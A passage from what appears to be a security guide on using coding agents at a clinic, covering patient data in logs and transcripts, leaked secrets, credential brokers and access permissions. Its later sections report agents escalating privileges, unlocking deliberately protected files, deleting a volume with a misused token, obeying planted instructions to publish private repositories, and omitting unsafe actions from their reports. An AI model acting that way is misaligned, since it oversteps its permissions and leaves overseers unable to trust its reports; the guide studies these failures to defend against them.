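The better choice depends largely on whether patient data is the subject of the work. The insurance agent works on patient data, but an agent that repairs a reminder program works on code, and the names in the table are incidental. Total exclusion seems right as the default for coding agents. If the clinic also needs an agent that reads records, it should set one up separately, with its own risk analysis and service account, and without the coding agent's tools. A developer shouldn't be able to turn either agent into the other during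 a session.

### Faults that only real data reveals

Excluding patient data has a drawback, because invented data contains only the problems its author thought of. Five of the 100 notes that Palacios and colleagues used were incomplete because the export had cut them off at its length limit. The longest note had 32,767 characters. A developer who tests an import program with ten short invented notes would not discover that the program loses the end of a long one.

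Real data can also contain misleading patterns. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), clinicians used Claude Code to build programs that read medical images. One program was meant to detect a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. A clinician pointed out that doctors often insert a drain after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so the program might learn to detect the drain instead. After the agent corrected for this, the share of false alarms that came from images with a drain fell from 40% to 19%. The researchers would have expected about 16% if drains had no effect.

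Nobody would have put that pattern into invented X-rays without already knowing about it. But the agent corrected for it using a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, so it didn't need to know who the patients were. The researchers also withheld the final test images from the agent throughout, which shows that an agent can do useful work with only part of the data.

Other faults that may appear only in real data include:

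- duplicate patients left over from a merger of two systems
- values in a format that the current program no longer produces
- queries that become slow only because a few patients have thousands of entries
- local abbreviations that no standard tool recognises

Fixing such a fault usually doesn't require real data, even though finding it does. The agent can write a query that returns only counts, such as how many phone numbers have each format. A developer reads the query, runs it on the live database and checks the result before passing it to the agent. The developer should leave out very small groups, since a count of one can point to a single patient. HHS sets no universal minimum group size, so the clinic has to choose its own. The agent can then use the counts to invent records with the same irregularities.

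Sometimes counts aren't enough to explain a fault, and someone has to open the record that failed. The developer can do that with their own access and describe the cause to the agent without the patient's details, for example "the message fails when the surname contains an apostrophe". The agent can then test its fix on an invented patient with the surname O'Sample.

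## Keeping patient data out of code, tests and logs

An agent that can't access the live database can still come across patient data, because people copy it into the places where they build software. The clinic's agent can read the whole repository, including a real appointment that a developer saved there a year ago, and it can make new copies of patient data.

### How one patient's details spread

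Suppose a reminder fails for one patient, and a developer pastes the appointment row into the agent's session. The agent turns the row into a test that prints the appointment, and commits it. The developer copies the test's output into the issue tracker, with a screenshot of the booking page. Within an hour, the patient's name and phone number are in the repository, the test output, the issue tracker and the agent's transcript.

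| Place | How patient data gets there | What to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Test fixture (the fixed input for a test) | Someone copies the record that caused a fault | An invented record with the same irregularity |
| Seed file (records that fill an empty database) | Someone exports live rows to save time | Invented appointments |
| Code comment | A developer explains a special case by naming the patient | A description of the unusual format |
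| Screenshot | Someone captures the live booking page | The same page in staging, with invented patients |
| Error message | The database quotes the value it rejected | An error code |
| Debug line | The program prints a whole record | The one field in question, from an invented record |
| Monitoring trace | The monitoring tool records full requests and answers | Times, sizes and error codes |
| Issue tracker | Staff paste in a complaint or part of a log | An internal reference |
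| Commit history | Git keeps earlier versions of every committed file | A check before each commit |
| Agent's transcript | The harness saves prompts and tool results | A session without patient data |

Developers can easily overlook that error messages can put patient data in logs. If the clinic's database requires phone numbers to be unique and a patient registers with a number already in use, PostgreSQL's error message includes that number. A program that logs errors in full will then log it.

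### What a log line should contain

Here are two ways to record the same failed reminder:

```python
# Prints the whole patient object
log.error("Reminder failed: %s", patient)

# Prints an internal reference and an error code
log.error("Reminder failed: job=%s code=%s", job.id, "PHONE_FORMAT")
```

If the patient object prints all its fields, as many do by default, the log will contain something like this:

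```text
Reminder failed: Patient(name='Ann Sample', born='1961-04-02',
  phone='+1 212 555 0143', reason='fertility consultation')

Reminder failed: job=88213 code=PHONE_FORMAT
```

The second line is also more useful for finding the fault, because it gives the cause and lets a developer count how often each code occurs. If someone needs the record, they can look up job 88213 with their own access.

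The reference should be a number that the program creates for the job. A medical record number would be a poor choice because other systems use it too. Anyone who can query the database can trace even a job number to a patient, so the log isn't de-identified and still needs access rules. But an agent without database access would learn only that a phone number had the wrong format. If all the message logs looked like this, the owner of the rule sheet could consider letting the agent read them.

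### Why to list the permitted fields

A program can filter its log entries with a blocklist, which names the fields it must not log, or an allowlist, which names the only fields it may log. Suppose a clinic's blocklist contains `name`, `phone` and `email`. If a developer later adds a field called `emergency_contact`, the program will start logging the phone numbers of patients' relatives, and no error will alert anyone to the problem.

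With an allowlist, the program leaves the new field out, and the worst likely result is that a developer misses some useful detail and asks for it. Both kinds of list will be incomplete at some point, but only a gap in a blocklist discloses patient data.

An allowlist checks the name of a field, not its contents. If `error_code` is a permitted field and a developer stores the messaging company's full reply in it, the log may contain "cannot deliver to +1 212 555 0143". The clinic should therefore restrict permitted fields to numbers, times and values from a fixed list.

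### How well software detects identifiers

Software can scan code, logs and transcripts for identifiers that got past these rules. There are three main methods:

- Patterns match text with a regular shape, such as the three, two and four digits of a Social Security number.
- Name recognition uses a model trained to label words as people, places or organisations. It can find names that no pattern would match, but it may also label a drug as a person.
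- A language model reads the passage and lists the identifiers. It can use context, for example to recognise that "4471" after "page Dr Sample on" is a pager number.

Palacios and colleagues measured recall (the share of real identifiers that a tool finds) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct) on their 100 cancer notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* gives comparable figures for intensive-care nursing notes with realistic fake identifiers.

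| Method | Cancer notes: recall | Cancer notes: precision | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 57.4% | 96.4% | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Name recognition | 77.3% | 34.4% | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 96.0% | 88.3% | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Name recognition and language model | – | – | 98.7% | 57.1% |

The rows aren't exactly comparable. Name recognition on the cancer notes combined a general-purpose model with patterns, while the nursing-note test used a model trained on clinical text. Patterns probably did better on the cancer notes because 72% of the identifiers there were dates, which follow regular formats. The nursing-note figures come from the half of the notes that the developer used to tune the tool. On the other half, the most thorough combination missed 10 of 889 identifiers, but nearly half of its flags were wrong.

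Scanning with 95% recall leaves 50 of every 1,000 identifiers in the text. If those 1,000 were spread evenly over 100 transcripts and the misses were independent, each transcript would have a 60% chance (0.95^10) of having all its identifiers removed, so about 40 of the 100 would still contain at least one. At 98.9% recall, about 10 would. Scanning is therefore useful as a second line of defence, but it can't make a log full of patient data safe to give to an agent.

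The right balance between recall and precision depends on where the clinic runs the scan. Masking a harmless word in stored logs does little damage, so high recall matters most there. A check that interrupts developers at every commit needs better precision, or they will start to ignore it.

Performance also varies with the text and the tool:

- The best models in *SHIELD* (2026), a test on 1,381 clinical notes, had an average recall of 90% across types of identifier, but none found more than 66% of locations.
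- *Not What the Doctor Ordered* reports that a combined score of recall and precision fell by 5% to 25% as texts got longer. Logs and transcripts can be very long, so it may help to scan them in short, overlapping pieces.
- OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a ready-made detector, found only 33% of the identifiers in the nursing notes with its default settings.

All these tests used clinical text. Code and logs contain far more long numbers and random codes, which could well cause more false alarms. The clinic should plant invented identifiers in a sample of its own logs and count how many the tool finds.

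The scanner also shouldn't let a language model dismiss its findings. When this was tried in the nursing-note tool, the model discarded about a quarter of the real identifiers. The tool's detectors sensibly report only the position and type of each identifier, because quoting it would create another copy.

### Transcripts and traces as a second store

Even if the code and logs are clean, the harness may have kept what the agent saw. According to Pearce's *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*, a saved session contains every prompt, every file the model read or edited, and every tool call with its result. If the agent ran a query that returned 200 appointments, all 200 can be in the session file. Anthropic says that only the operating system's file permissions protect these plaintext files.

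Developers have reasons to keep transcripts longer than the default 30 days. In *I investigated the storage location and retention period*, tsukuboshi notes that they contain past design decisions. Willison (2025) had 379 MB of transcripts and published a setting that delays their deletion by 274 years. This setting may be harmless for hobby projects, but on a clinic's laptop it could create a long-lived archive of patient data that no one in charge of privacy knows about.

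The clinic should set rules for transcripts as it would for any other store that might contain patient data:

- Set a short retention period centrally, perhaps seven days, so that individual developers can't extend it.
- Exclude the transcript folder from laptop backups, which could otherwise keep copies for years.
- Forbid developers to attach transcripts to issues or bug reports unless someone has checked them.
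- Turn off saving where nobody needs the record. Claude Code has an option for this in its non-interactive mode, which automated jobs use.
- Check what the automatic clean-up leaves behind, since it skips some files in Claude Code's folder.

How long data is kept also depends on the account. Anthropic keeps data for five years if a user on a consumer plan has allowed it to use their sessions to improve its models. A developer who uses a personal account for a quick fix could therefore create a copy of patient data that lasts much longer than anything on the laptop.

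Deleting transcripts quickly also removes evidence of what the agent saw. For the nursing-note tool, for example, a later audit of the session logs found no text from the notes. Claude Code wrote the tool's software, but the developer never gave it the notes. It could run an evaluation program that returned only counts and rates, while the developer read the missed identifiers separately and described them to it with fictional examples. During the study, this separation depended on the agent's instructions and the program's limited output. The developer has since reported also blocking access in the agent's configuration.

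The clinic could do both by scanning each week's transcripts before it deletes them. It could also keep a separate, longer-term log of which tool the agent called, when, and whether the harness allowed the call, but not the contents.

Monitoring traces, timed records of each step in a request, raise the same problem in the software that the agent writes. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring, defines a record for each call to a model in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, and recommends leaving out prompts and answers by default. But the AI SDK, a toolkit for building applications on language models, records both by default once monitoring is on. If the agent used it to add a chatbot to the clinic's website, patients' questions could be sent to the monitoring company unless someone switched off `recordInputs` and `recordOutputs`.

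AWS's design for agents that handle patient data also includes a scan of the stored logs for anything the masking missed. But a name that gets past the masking would still stay in the unalterable audit trail for six years. The case for recording only references and codes is strongest for logs that can't be changed.

### Why deleting a file is not enough

Git stores a snapshot of the project with each commit. A deleted file remains in earlier snapshots, so anyone with a full copy of the repository can retrieve it. If the clinic finds a real patient's data in an old test fixture, it has to rewrite the Git history to remove the data.

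GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* and instructions from the US Department of Veterans Affairs describe similar steps:

1. Rewrite a local copy of the repository with a tool called git-filter-repo, which removes the file from every commit.
2. Replace the version on GitHub with the rewritten one.
3. Ask GitHub's support team to remove cached pages and references in pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review), which can still show the old commits.
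4. Have every colleague clean up their own copy.

The last step often goes wrong. The department warns that merging a branch based on the old history brings the patient data back. A coding agent that picks up a half-finished branch from last month could easily do this. If the repository was public, the clinic can't delete copies that strangers made, so it may still have to report a breach even after a successful clean-up.

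The problem is older than coding agents. In 2020, the security researcher Jelle Ursem found at least nine US organisations exposing a total of 150,000 to 200,000 patient records through public repositories, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Data Leaks on GitHub*.

In a similar case, an employee of Med-Data, a company that handles billing for hospitals, uploaded patients' files to GitHub between December 2018 and September 2019. The files included Social Security numbers and diagnoses, according to the HIPAA Journal's *Med-Data Settles Data Breach Lawsuit for $7 Million*. Med-Data removed the repositories in December 2020, days after a journalist sent it the links, according to *Good luck explaining to HHS why your PHI is in GitHub's vault* (2021). By then, the files had probably been public for more than a year. The HIPAA Journal also reports that the breach affected 135,908 people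 and that the files had gone into GitHub's Arctic Code Vault, a long-term archive.

Researchers who publish their code have also exposed health data from UK Biobank, which holds records on half a million volunteers. In *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Rocher and Morley cite a Guardian investigation from March 2026 that counted at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file contained hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people.

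UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, disputes how serious this was. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, he tells participants that the files contained no names, addresses or exact dates of birth, and that there is no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. The Guardian did identify one participant, but it used details that person had volunteered. Rocher and Morley reply that two easily known facts were enough to identify the person. Their argument is stronger, because a colleague or relative might already know both facts.

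UK Biobank's response is still a useful model. Researchers must run their code through a checking tool before publishing it, and an automated search looks for participant data in public repositories every day. With a few exceptions, UK Biobank now releases data only on its own online platform. This is probably the most effective measure, because it keeps researchers from holding copies that they could publish by accident.

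### Pilots and applications built with AI

Unfinished software can also expose patient data. Deer Oaks, a US provider of psychological care, left discharge summaries publicly accessible online from at least December 2021 until May 2023, and search engines stored copies. Deer Oaks attributed the exposure to a coding error in a pilot version of its patient portal. HHS found that the exposure had disclosed the data of 35 people and that Deer Oaks had failed to carry out an accurate and thorough risk analysis. HHS announced a settlement with Deer Oaks in July 2025.

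Deer Oaks paid $225,000 and accepted two years of monitoring. The settlement also covers a network breach in August 2023, after which the company notified 171,871 people, so the sum doesn't show what the coding error alone would have cost. HHS doesn't mention AI in its account, but a coding agent could make the same kind of error, and a pilot is the sort of project a team might give to one.

AI tools now let people who have never written software publish an application in an afternoon. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. One was a hospital's application with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, and another exposed conversations with patients at a long-term care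 facility for children.

The size of the problem is uncertain. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which draws on WIRED's report of the same research, describes more than 5,000 applications with essentially no security controls. Close to 2,000 of them appeared to expose private data. Axios verified several exposed applications itself, including one that listed a health company's clinical trials, but attributes the hospital example to Red Access.

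Replit and Base44 objected that a public application isn't evidence of a breach, because users can choose to make their work public. Base44 added that Red Access had withheld the addresses Base44 needed to investigate. The first objection is fair for an application like a holiday planner but much weaker for one that holds patient records, especially since Red Access found that some of the tools made applications public by default.

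The clinic can require a login for every prototype and forbid staff to publish one from a personal account. It should also fill every prototype with invented patients, so that a wrong privacy setting would expose only made-up appointments.

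## Passwords, keys and tokens

A repository with no patient data can still contain the password to a database of patient records. The third hard limit therefore forbids the agent from holding or committing secrets. An agent can break this limit without looking for a secret, because developers often keep passwords and keys in the same folders as the code.

### How a secret spreads in one session

Suppose the clinic's reminder program reads its settings from a file called `.env`, as many programs do. The file contains the test database's address and password, and the key for the company that sends the text messages. The agent runs the tests, gets a connection error and opens the file to check the address. The harness adds the whole file to the prompt, so the password and the key go to the model provider and into the local transcript.

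The agent then writes a short script to test the connection and puts the password in it. When the script fails, the agent changes it to print the full connection details, which puts the password in the test log. Finally, the agent commits its work with a command that includes every new file, including the script. The password is now in the repository's permanent history, even if the fix for the reminders is correct.

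A developer can start the same process by pasting a key into the session and asking the agent to try it. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the process into five stages:

1. Someone puts a secret where the agent can read it.
2. The software copies it into the prompt, logs, generated code and error messages.
3. A mistake or a hostile instruction leads the agent to disclose or misuse it.
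4. The secret gives access to everything its permissions allow.
5. The secret goes on working outside the session, for anyone who has a copy.

Keeping secrets away from the agent prevents the first two stages. If that fails, the damage depends on what the secret permits and how long the secret stays valid.

Printing a secret is riskier with an agent than with an ordinary program. A token printed during debugging usually appears only on the developer's own screen, but an agent's harness adds printed output to the prompt. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and found 520 that exposed credentials. Printed or logged output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems the paper attributed to careless development. One skill for Google's office software printed both the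 user's access token and the token for obtaining new ones.

### The approvals that saved passwords

Claude Code has also written secrets into its own settings. When a developer approves a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code may save the exact command in a file in the project folder, including any password typed into it. At the clinic, the file might look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
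    "allow": [
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=sample-only psql -h test-db -c 'SELECT 1')"
    ]
  }
}
```

GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that Claude Code sets Git to ignore the file, but only in the developer's personal configuration. The protection therefore applies only on that developer's laptop and isn't shared with the project.

In early November 2026, the security company Apiiro found 1,122 public copies of the file that contained at least one real secret, about 1% of the copies it examined. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, more than a third of the 1,379 distinct secrets gave direct access to a database. One of the secrets was the owner's password for the database of a medical-records application.

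The evidence is against the argument by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, that people must have created the exposed files by hand and committed them. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian checked about 3,000 of the leaks and found every secret inside a rule of exactly the form that the approval prompt writes. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* adds that Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories.

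GitGuardian counted 31,088 credentials, many more than Apiiro did, because it included everything uploaded since January 2025. Monthly leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

### Leaking a secret and misusing one

A secret leaks when it reaches a place or person that shouldn't have it. An agent can also misuse a secret without leaking it, by using it for an unintended purpose. At PocketOS, for example, the agent deleted a volume using a token meant for managing web domains.

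*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes one case of each kind. In 2025, a hostile message in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token was not exposed, but it gave access to every repository the user could reach. In 2026, a crafted title on a proposed code change led several companies' agents to disclose the secrets stored in their environment.

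The clinic needs different measures for leaked keys and for misuse. A scanner can find a leaked key in a file, but misuse may leave nothing for a scanner to find, because the service receives an ordinary request with a valid token. Narrower permissions limit the damage in both cases.

### How many secrets leak

The most widely quoted figures come from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual count based mainly on public GitHub commits.

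| What GitGuardian counted | Result |
|---|---|
| New secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025 | 28.65 million, up 34% on 2024 |
| Leak rate in commits co-written with Claude Code | 3.2%, against 1.5% for all public commits |
| Secrets in MCP configuration files | 24,008, of which 2,117 worked when found |
| Secrets confirmed as valid in 2022 | Over 64% still valid in January 2026 |

An MCP configuration file specifies how the harness connects to outside tools. GitGuardian attributes many of the leaks in these files to the tools' set-up guides, which often show a key typed directly into the file. A developer who follows the example and commits the file leaks the key.

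GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, probably because developers are less careful with code they don't expect strangers to see. A coding agent works mostly in internal repositories, so it's likely to come across old secrets during ordinary work.

GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it benefits when companies think leaks are common and growing. Its counts also depend on what its detectors recognise. Kenney and colleagues make a similar point about the previous year's figures and add that detecting a secret doesn't prove it worked or that anyone used it.

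### What the Claude Code comparison can't show

The 3.2% figure doesn't prove that Claude Code doubles the risk of a leak, because GitGuardian didn't compare similar people doing similar work. In its press release, GitGuardian (2026) suggests that AI tools attract less experienced developers, who may ignore warnings or tell the agent to include a secret. Their projects may also connect to more outside services and so need more keys.

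From April 2025, the commits co-written with Claude Code also had about twice as many lines as the others, which gave each one more lines where a secret could appear. That gap closed by the end of the year. GitGuardian identified Claude Code's work from a co-author line in the commit, so it counted a commit as human work if a developer removed that line.

Claude Code's rate changed considerably over the year, peaking at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August 2025 and falling to 13 by December, about the same as for human developers. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* notes that the rates began to converge around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The new model may have contributed, but the tool's users were also changing quickly. The figures also seem inconsistent, since the yearly average of 3.2% (32 per 1,000) is higher than the August peak. GitGuardian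 doesn't explain this.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which has a better comparison group, suggests the opposite for agents in general. It compared code changes by five agents with changes that people made in repositories where agents also worked. Text that looked like a hardcoded credential appeared in 0.9% of the agents' changes and 2.2% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was 3.3%, but that represents only about eight of 241 changes, and its typical change was more than nine times as long as a human one. The data ends in July 2025, before Claude Code's rate fell in GitGuardian's figures.

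There isn't good evidence that coding agents leak more secrets than people working on the same projects. The clinic still has enough reason to act, because even a human rate of leaks is too high for credentials that open patient records.

### Removing secrets from the workspace

The clinic should start by removing secrets from every folder the agent can read. Deleting one `.env` file is not enough. In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud collected secrets from thousands of developers' machines and build servers. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 of these machines and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell settings, build output and editor configuration.

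Moving a secret from a file to an environment variable, as is commonly advised, keeps it out of commits but not away from the agent. Environment variables are values that the operating system passes to a program, and an agent that can run commands can usually print its own. It might do so while investigating a failed connection.

The harness can block the agent from opening some files. An example configuration from Anthropic denies Claude Code access to `.env` files and a folder called `secrets`. This is worth setting up, but a program the agent runs may still open the same files, so secrets shouldn't be kept in them.

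The agent still has to run its tests. The clinic can give it a disposable database that runs on the same machine, contains only invented appointments, accepts only local connections and needs no password. A small stand-in program can accept each text message and record that it arrived. The agent doesn't need the real messaging service to fix the late reminders, because the fault depends on when the clinic's software sends a message.

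### Scanning before commit and at push

Some secrets will remain, so the clinic should scan for them before each commit and again at push, when the developer or agent sends commits to the shared server. The commit check keeps secrets out of the repository's history, but it runs on the developer's machine, where one extra option on the Git command skips it. The push check runs on the server and is much harder to avoid.

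Scanners are fairly good at finding keys with a recognisable format, such as a provider's prefix, but a password that someone typed into a command can look like any other word. Of the 1,122 settings files in which Apiiro found secrets, the popular scanner gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Both missed the same 215 files, so together they caught only about 81%.

It therefore helps to block files that often contain secrets, regardless of their contents. GitLab recommends a rule to reject any push that adds Claude Code's local settings file. The rule doesn't check changes to a copy already in the repository, and a rule set for a group of projects applies only to projects created later. The clinic would have to remove existing copies first and then add the rule to each existing project.

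Scanning a repository also can't find a secret that never reached it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that agents can leak secrets through temporary output that nobody stores in a scannable form. If a push check catches the test database's password in the agent's script, the password has already been in the prompt, so the clinic should replace it even though the check worked.

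### Short-lived tokens for one task

The clinic can make a copied secret less useful in three ways.

| Restriction | Example for the late reminders | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Short life | The token expires after an hour | Use of a copy that someone finds next week |
| Narrow permissions | It can read one issue and push to one branch | Deleting the repository or reading another one |
| Tied to a key | It works only with a second key, which never leaves the machine | Use of a stolen copy from another machine |

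Expiry alone does little against an agent that misuses its token, because an hour is more than enough time to delete a database. Narrow permissions matter more. For services that don't offer them, the clinic should use a separate account with very little in it.

In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe a platform that creates a new identity each time an agent starts and deletes it when the agent stops, which by default happens after five idle minutes. So nobody has to remember to cancel access after the task. They are describing their own product and don't report a security test.

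Agents increasingly pass parts of a task to other agents, which shouldn't get more access than the agent that handed them the work. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tests a program of about 160 lines that issues tokens for these handoffs. Each agent can add restrictions to its token but can't remove any. The program blocked all four attacks in the test, including token theft and an attempt to gain extra privileges, while all four succeeded in an ordinary set-up. The test was small and the researchers chose the attacks, but the approach has the advantage of checking tokens without a model.

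Ganesan proposes keeping a key for each service in secure hardware and having a person sign a statement of what the agent may do with it. Ganesan hasn't yet built the full design, but many of its parts already exist, including tokens tied to a key and temporary cloud credentials that replace stored ones.

### One request through a credential broker

A token with narrow permissions that expires after an hour is still a secret, so the third limit bars the agent from seeing it. A credential broker keeps the token hidden by adding it to the agent's requests after they leave the agent.

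Suppose the agent needs to read issue 212, a receptionist's report about the late reminders, on the clinic's code-hosting service.

1. The agent sends the broker a request for issue 212, with no token in it.
2. The broker identifies the agent and the task it is working on.
3. It checks the request against the rules for that task, which allow the agent to read issue 212 and comment on it. It would refuse a request to delete the repository.
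4. It takes the token from its own store and adds it to the request.
5. It sends the request over an encrypted connection to the code-hosting service, at an address the agent can't change.
6. The service checks the token and returns the issue.
7. The broker records the call without the token and passes the reply to the agent.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a broker of this kind, which a healthcare technology company built after finding a dozen keys in one agent's start-up file. The broker runs beside each agent in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files. It even adds the model provider's key, which a harness would otherwise have to hold. It limits the destination, size and number of requests, so the single-issue rule in step 3 is stricter than anything Maiti describes.

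Ganesan's design requires the broker to run outside the agent's account or sandbox, because if both ran under the same user account, the agent could probably read the broker's files and take the tokens.

A broker also puts many secrets in one place. GitGuardian found that a flaw in Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers, exposed an overprivileged token. The token gave control of more than 3,000 hosted servers and access to the keys of thousands of customers. A clinic that runs its own broker avoids sharing this risk with other customers, but must secure the broker itself.

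### The Corvic test

Most of the evidence for brokers comes from the people who build them. In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic tested the broker their company sells. The agent's code received only the names of the available connections, and Corvic's vault added the credentials outside the environment where that code ran.

The researchers ran two experiments, each with one connection, and decided beforehand what a secure result would look like for each check. All 16 checks passed:

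- A request to GitHub succeeded, although the program that sent it contained no credential.
- The program found no credential in its environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in its own copy of the request.
- Three websites that send back whatever they receive showed no sign of a credential.
- An unrelated service that requires a login refused the program's requests, so the vault had not sent it the GitHub credential.
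- The program couldn't reach the addresses where cloud machines can obtain credentials of their own.

The other connection, to a US economic data service called FRED, failed. FRED requires the key in the web address, but someone had configured the vault to send it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. No credential leaked, and the researchers scored the failure separately from the security checks. But a developer in a hurry might respond to such a failure by pasting the key into the session, so the clinic should test each connection before an agent needs it.

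Kenney and colleagues also scored several threats with and without the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. These scores are their own judgement, not measurements.

| Threat | Without the vault | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The agent sends a credential to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Someone reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
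| Hidden instructions in data mislead the agent | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has more access than it needs | 20 | 15 |

The last row matters most for the clinic. A token that can delete the clinic's servers is almost as dangerous in a vault as outside one, because the agent can still use it through the vault. The drop from 25 to 4 for pasted secrets also seems too large, since a vault gives developers less reason to paste a key but can't stop them.

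Sixteen checks are enough to show that the product worked as designed that day, but they didn't cover a service that redirects the request elsewhere or an approved service that an attacker has taken over. An independent team would need to test both cases before a clinic could rely on the result.

### Rotating secrets

Rotating a secret means issuing a new one and cancelling the old one. The clinic should do this on a schedule, and immediately after any leak. Apiiro advises rotating the secret first and cleaning up the repository afterwards, because copies of the secret can survive elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that credentials removed from 107 repositories were still present in more than 50 independent copies of those repositories.

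GitGuardian's figures suggest that teams rarely cancel a leaked secret later if they don't do it soon. Of the valid secrets it found in 2025, 77% still worked when it retested them, compared with 64% of those from 2022, so three more years made only a modest difference. Some of these secrets open nothing important. GitGuardian plausibly explains the rest by saying that the same secret is used in so many programs and settings that teams are afraid of breaking something if they cancel it.

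Rotating a token is much easier if a broker holds the only copy, because the clinic can then replace the token in one place without affecting the agent.

### A team making 2,000 commits a month

A rough calculation shows how these measures fit together. It assumes that:

- an agent helps to write all 2,000 commits
- the team's private repositories leak at the same rate as public GitHub
- scanning catches 80% of secrets, roughly what the two scanners managed together on Apiiro's files
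- nobody finds the secrets that scanning misses

| Leak rate | Secrets a month | Missed by scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's 2025 average, 32 per 1,000 commits | 64 | 13 |
| All public commits in 2025, 15 per 1,000 | 30 | 6 |
| Claude Code in December 2025, 13 per 1,000 | 26 | 5 |

The real numbers could be quite different. Internal repositories contain secrets more often than public ones, which would raise the numbers. The 80% catch rate may also be too high. Some of the teams counted in the public rates already scan their code, so the secrets that still leaked are probably harder to detect.

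How long the secrets last matters more than which rate is right. At the highest rate, about 150 missed secrets would still work after a year if none expired. If each one expired within 30 days, no more than about 13 would work at any time. If they were all one-hour tokens, they would work for a combined total of 13 hours a month at most.

Scanning would stop the other 51 secrets from reaching the shared repository, but the agent would probably have seen most of them already. The team would still have to replace all 64, about three every working day, and few teams would keep that up for long. To reduce that work, the team would have to remove the secrets from the agent's workspace.

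## Changes to access permissions

An agent with no secrets in its workspace can still get them if it can give itself permission to read the clinic's secrets store. The same power would let it add write permission to its read-only database role, or add patients' names to a view that omits them. Without the fourth hard limit, on changing access, the agent could remove the other three whenever it had a reason to.

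### How a "permission denied" error leads to a permission change

The reason is often an ordinary error. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simple tasks in which they hit an error, such as a missing file or a refused permission, with no attacker involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agent responded with at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity.

Two of the seven error types concerned permissions. In 144 runs on these two types with OpenAI's GPT-5, the researchers counted 66 cases of an agent raising its own privileges and 13 of an agent changing access controls. In half of these runs, the user had asked for a protected file, so some of the agents were arguably doing what the user wanted. In the other half, the user only wanted a summary of a file that the agent couldn't open, on a machine that accepted administrator commands without a password.

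In one run, an agent that couldn't read a file searched the machine and found a log of administrator commands. It learned from the log that it could run such commands too, and used one to print all the environment variables. The output contained the protected value and the researchers' OpenAI key. Across all models, the agents' final reports omitted 41% of the unsafe actions that succeeded.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions, using another model to simulate both the user and the computer. The agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each unlocked the file or bypassed the restriction in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. In one session, Terra tried to make the file writable, was refused, and found a flag that it correctly identified as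 deliberate protection. It cleared the flag, edited the file and did not lock it again.

A file may be read-only by mistake, and many developers would readily unlock it. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a rule in the instruction file against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With this rule, Terra and DeepSeek no longer got round the block, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. The computer was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real work. Even so, the results suggest that a written rule would be enough for a clinic using Terra or DeepSeek, but not for one using Kimi K3.

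### Where access is decided

| Place | What it controls | A change that widens access |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud roles | What each account can do to servers, storage and backups | Adding a permission to the agent's role |
| Database grants | Which tables a login can read or change | Granting the agent's role access to the appointments table |
| Row-level rules | Which rows of a table a login can see | Turning off the rule that shows each branch of the clinic only its own patients |
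| Repository and branch settings | Who can merge code, and after which checks | Removing the required review |
| Deployment workflows | What the pipeline runs, and with which credentials | Adding a step that runs the agent's script with the pipeline's credentials |
| Harness settings | What the agent can do without asking | Allowing a command that used to need approval |
| Instruction file | Nothing by itself, but later sessions read it | Deleting the line that forbids permission changes |

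Some permissions widen access even though this isn't obvious from their names. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of excess permissions in cloud applications, classifies the right to create or update a function on AWS's Lambda service as privilege escalation. A Lambda function is a small program that runs under its own role, so anyone who can replace its code can use that role. The study also classifies stopping the audit log as evading defences. The clinic should treat both as changes to access.

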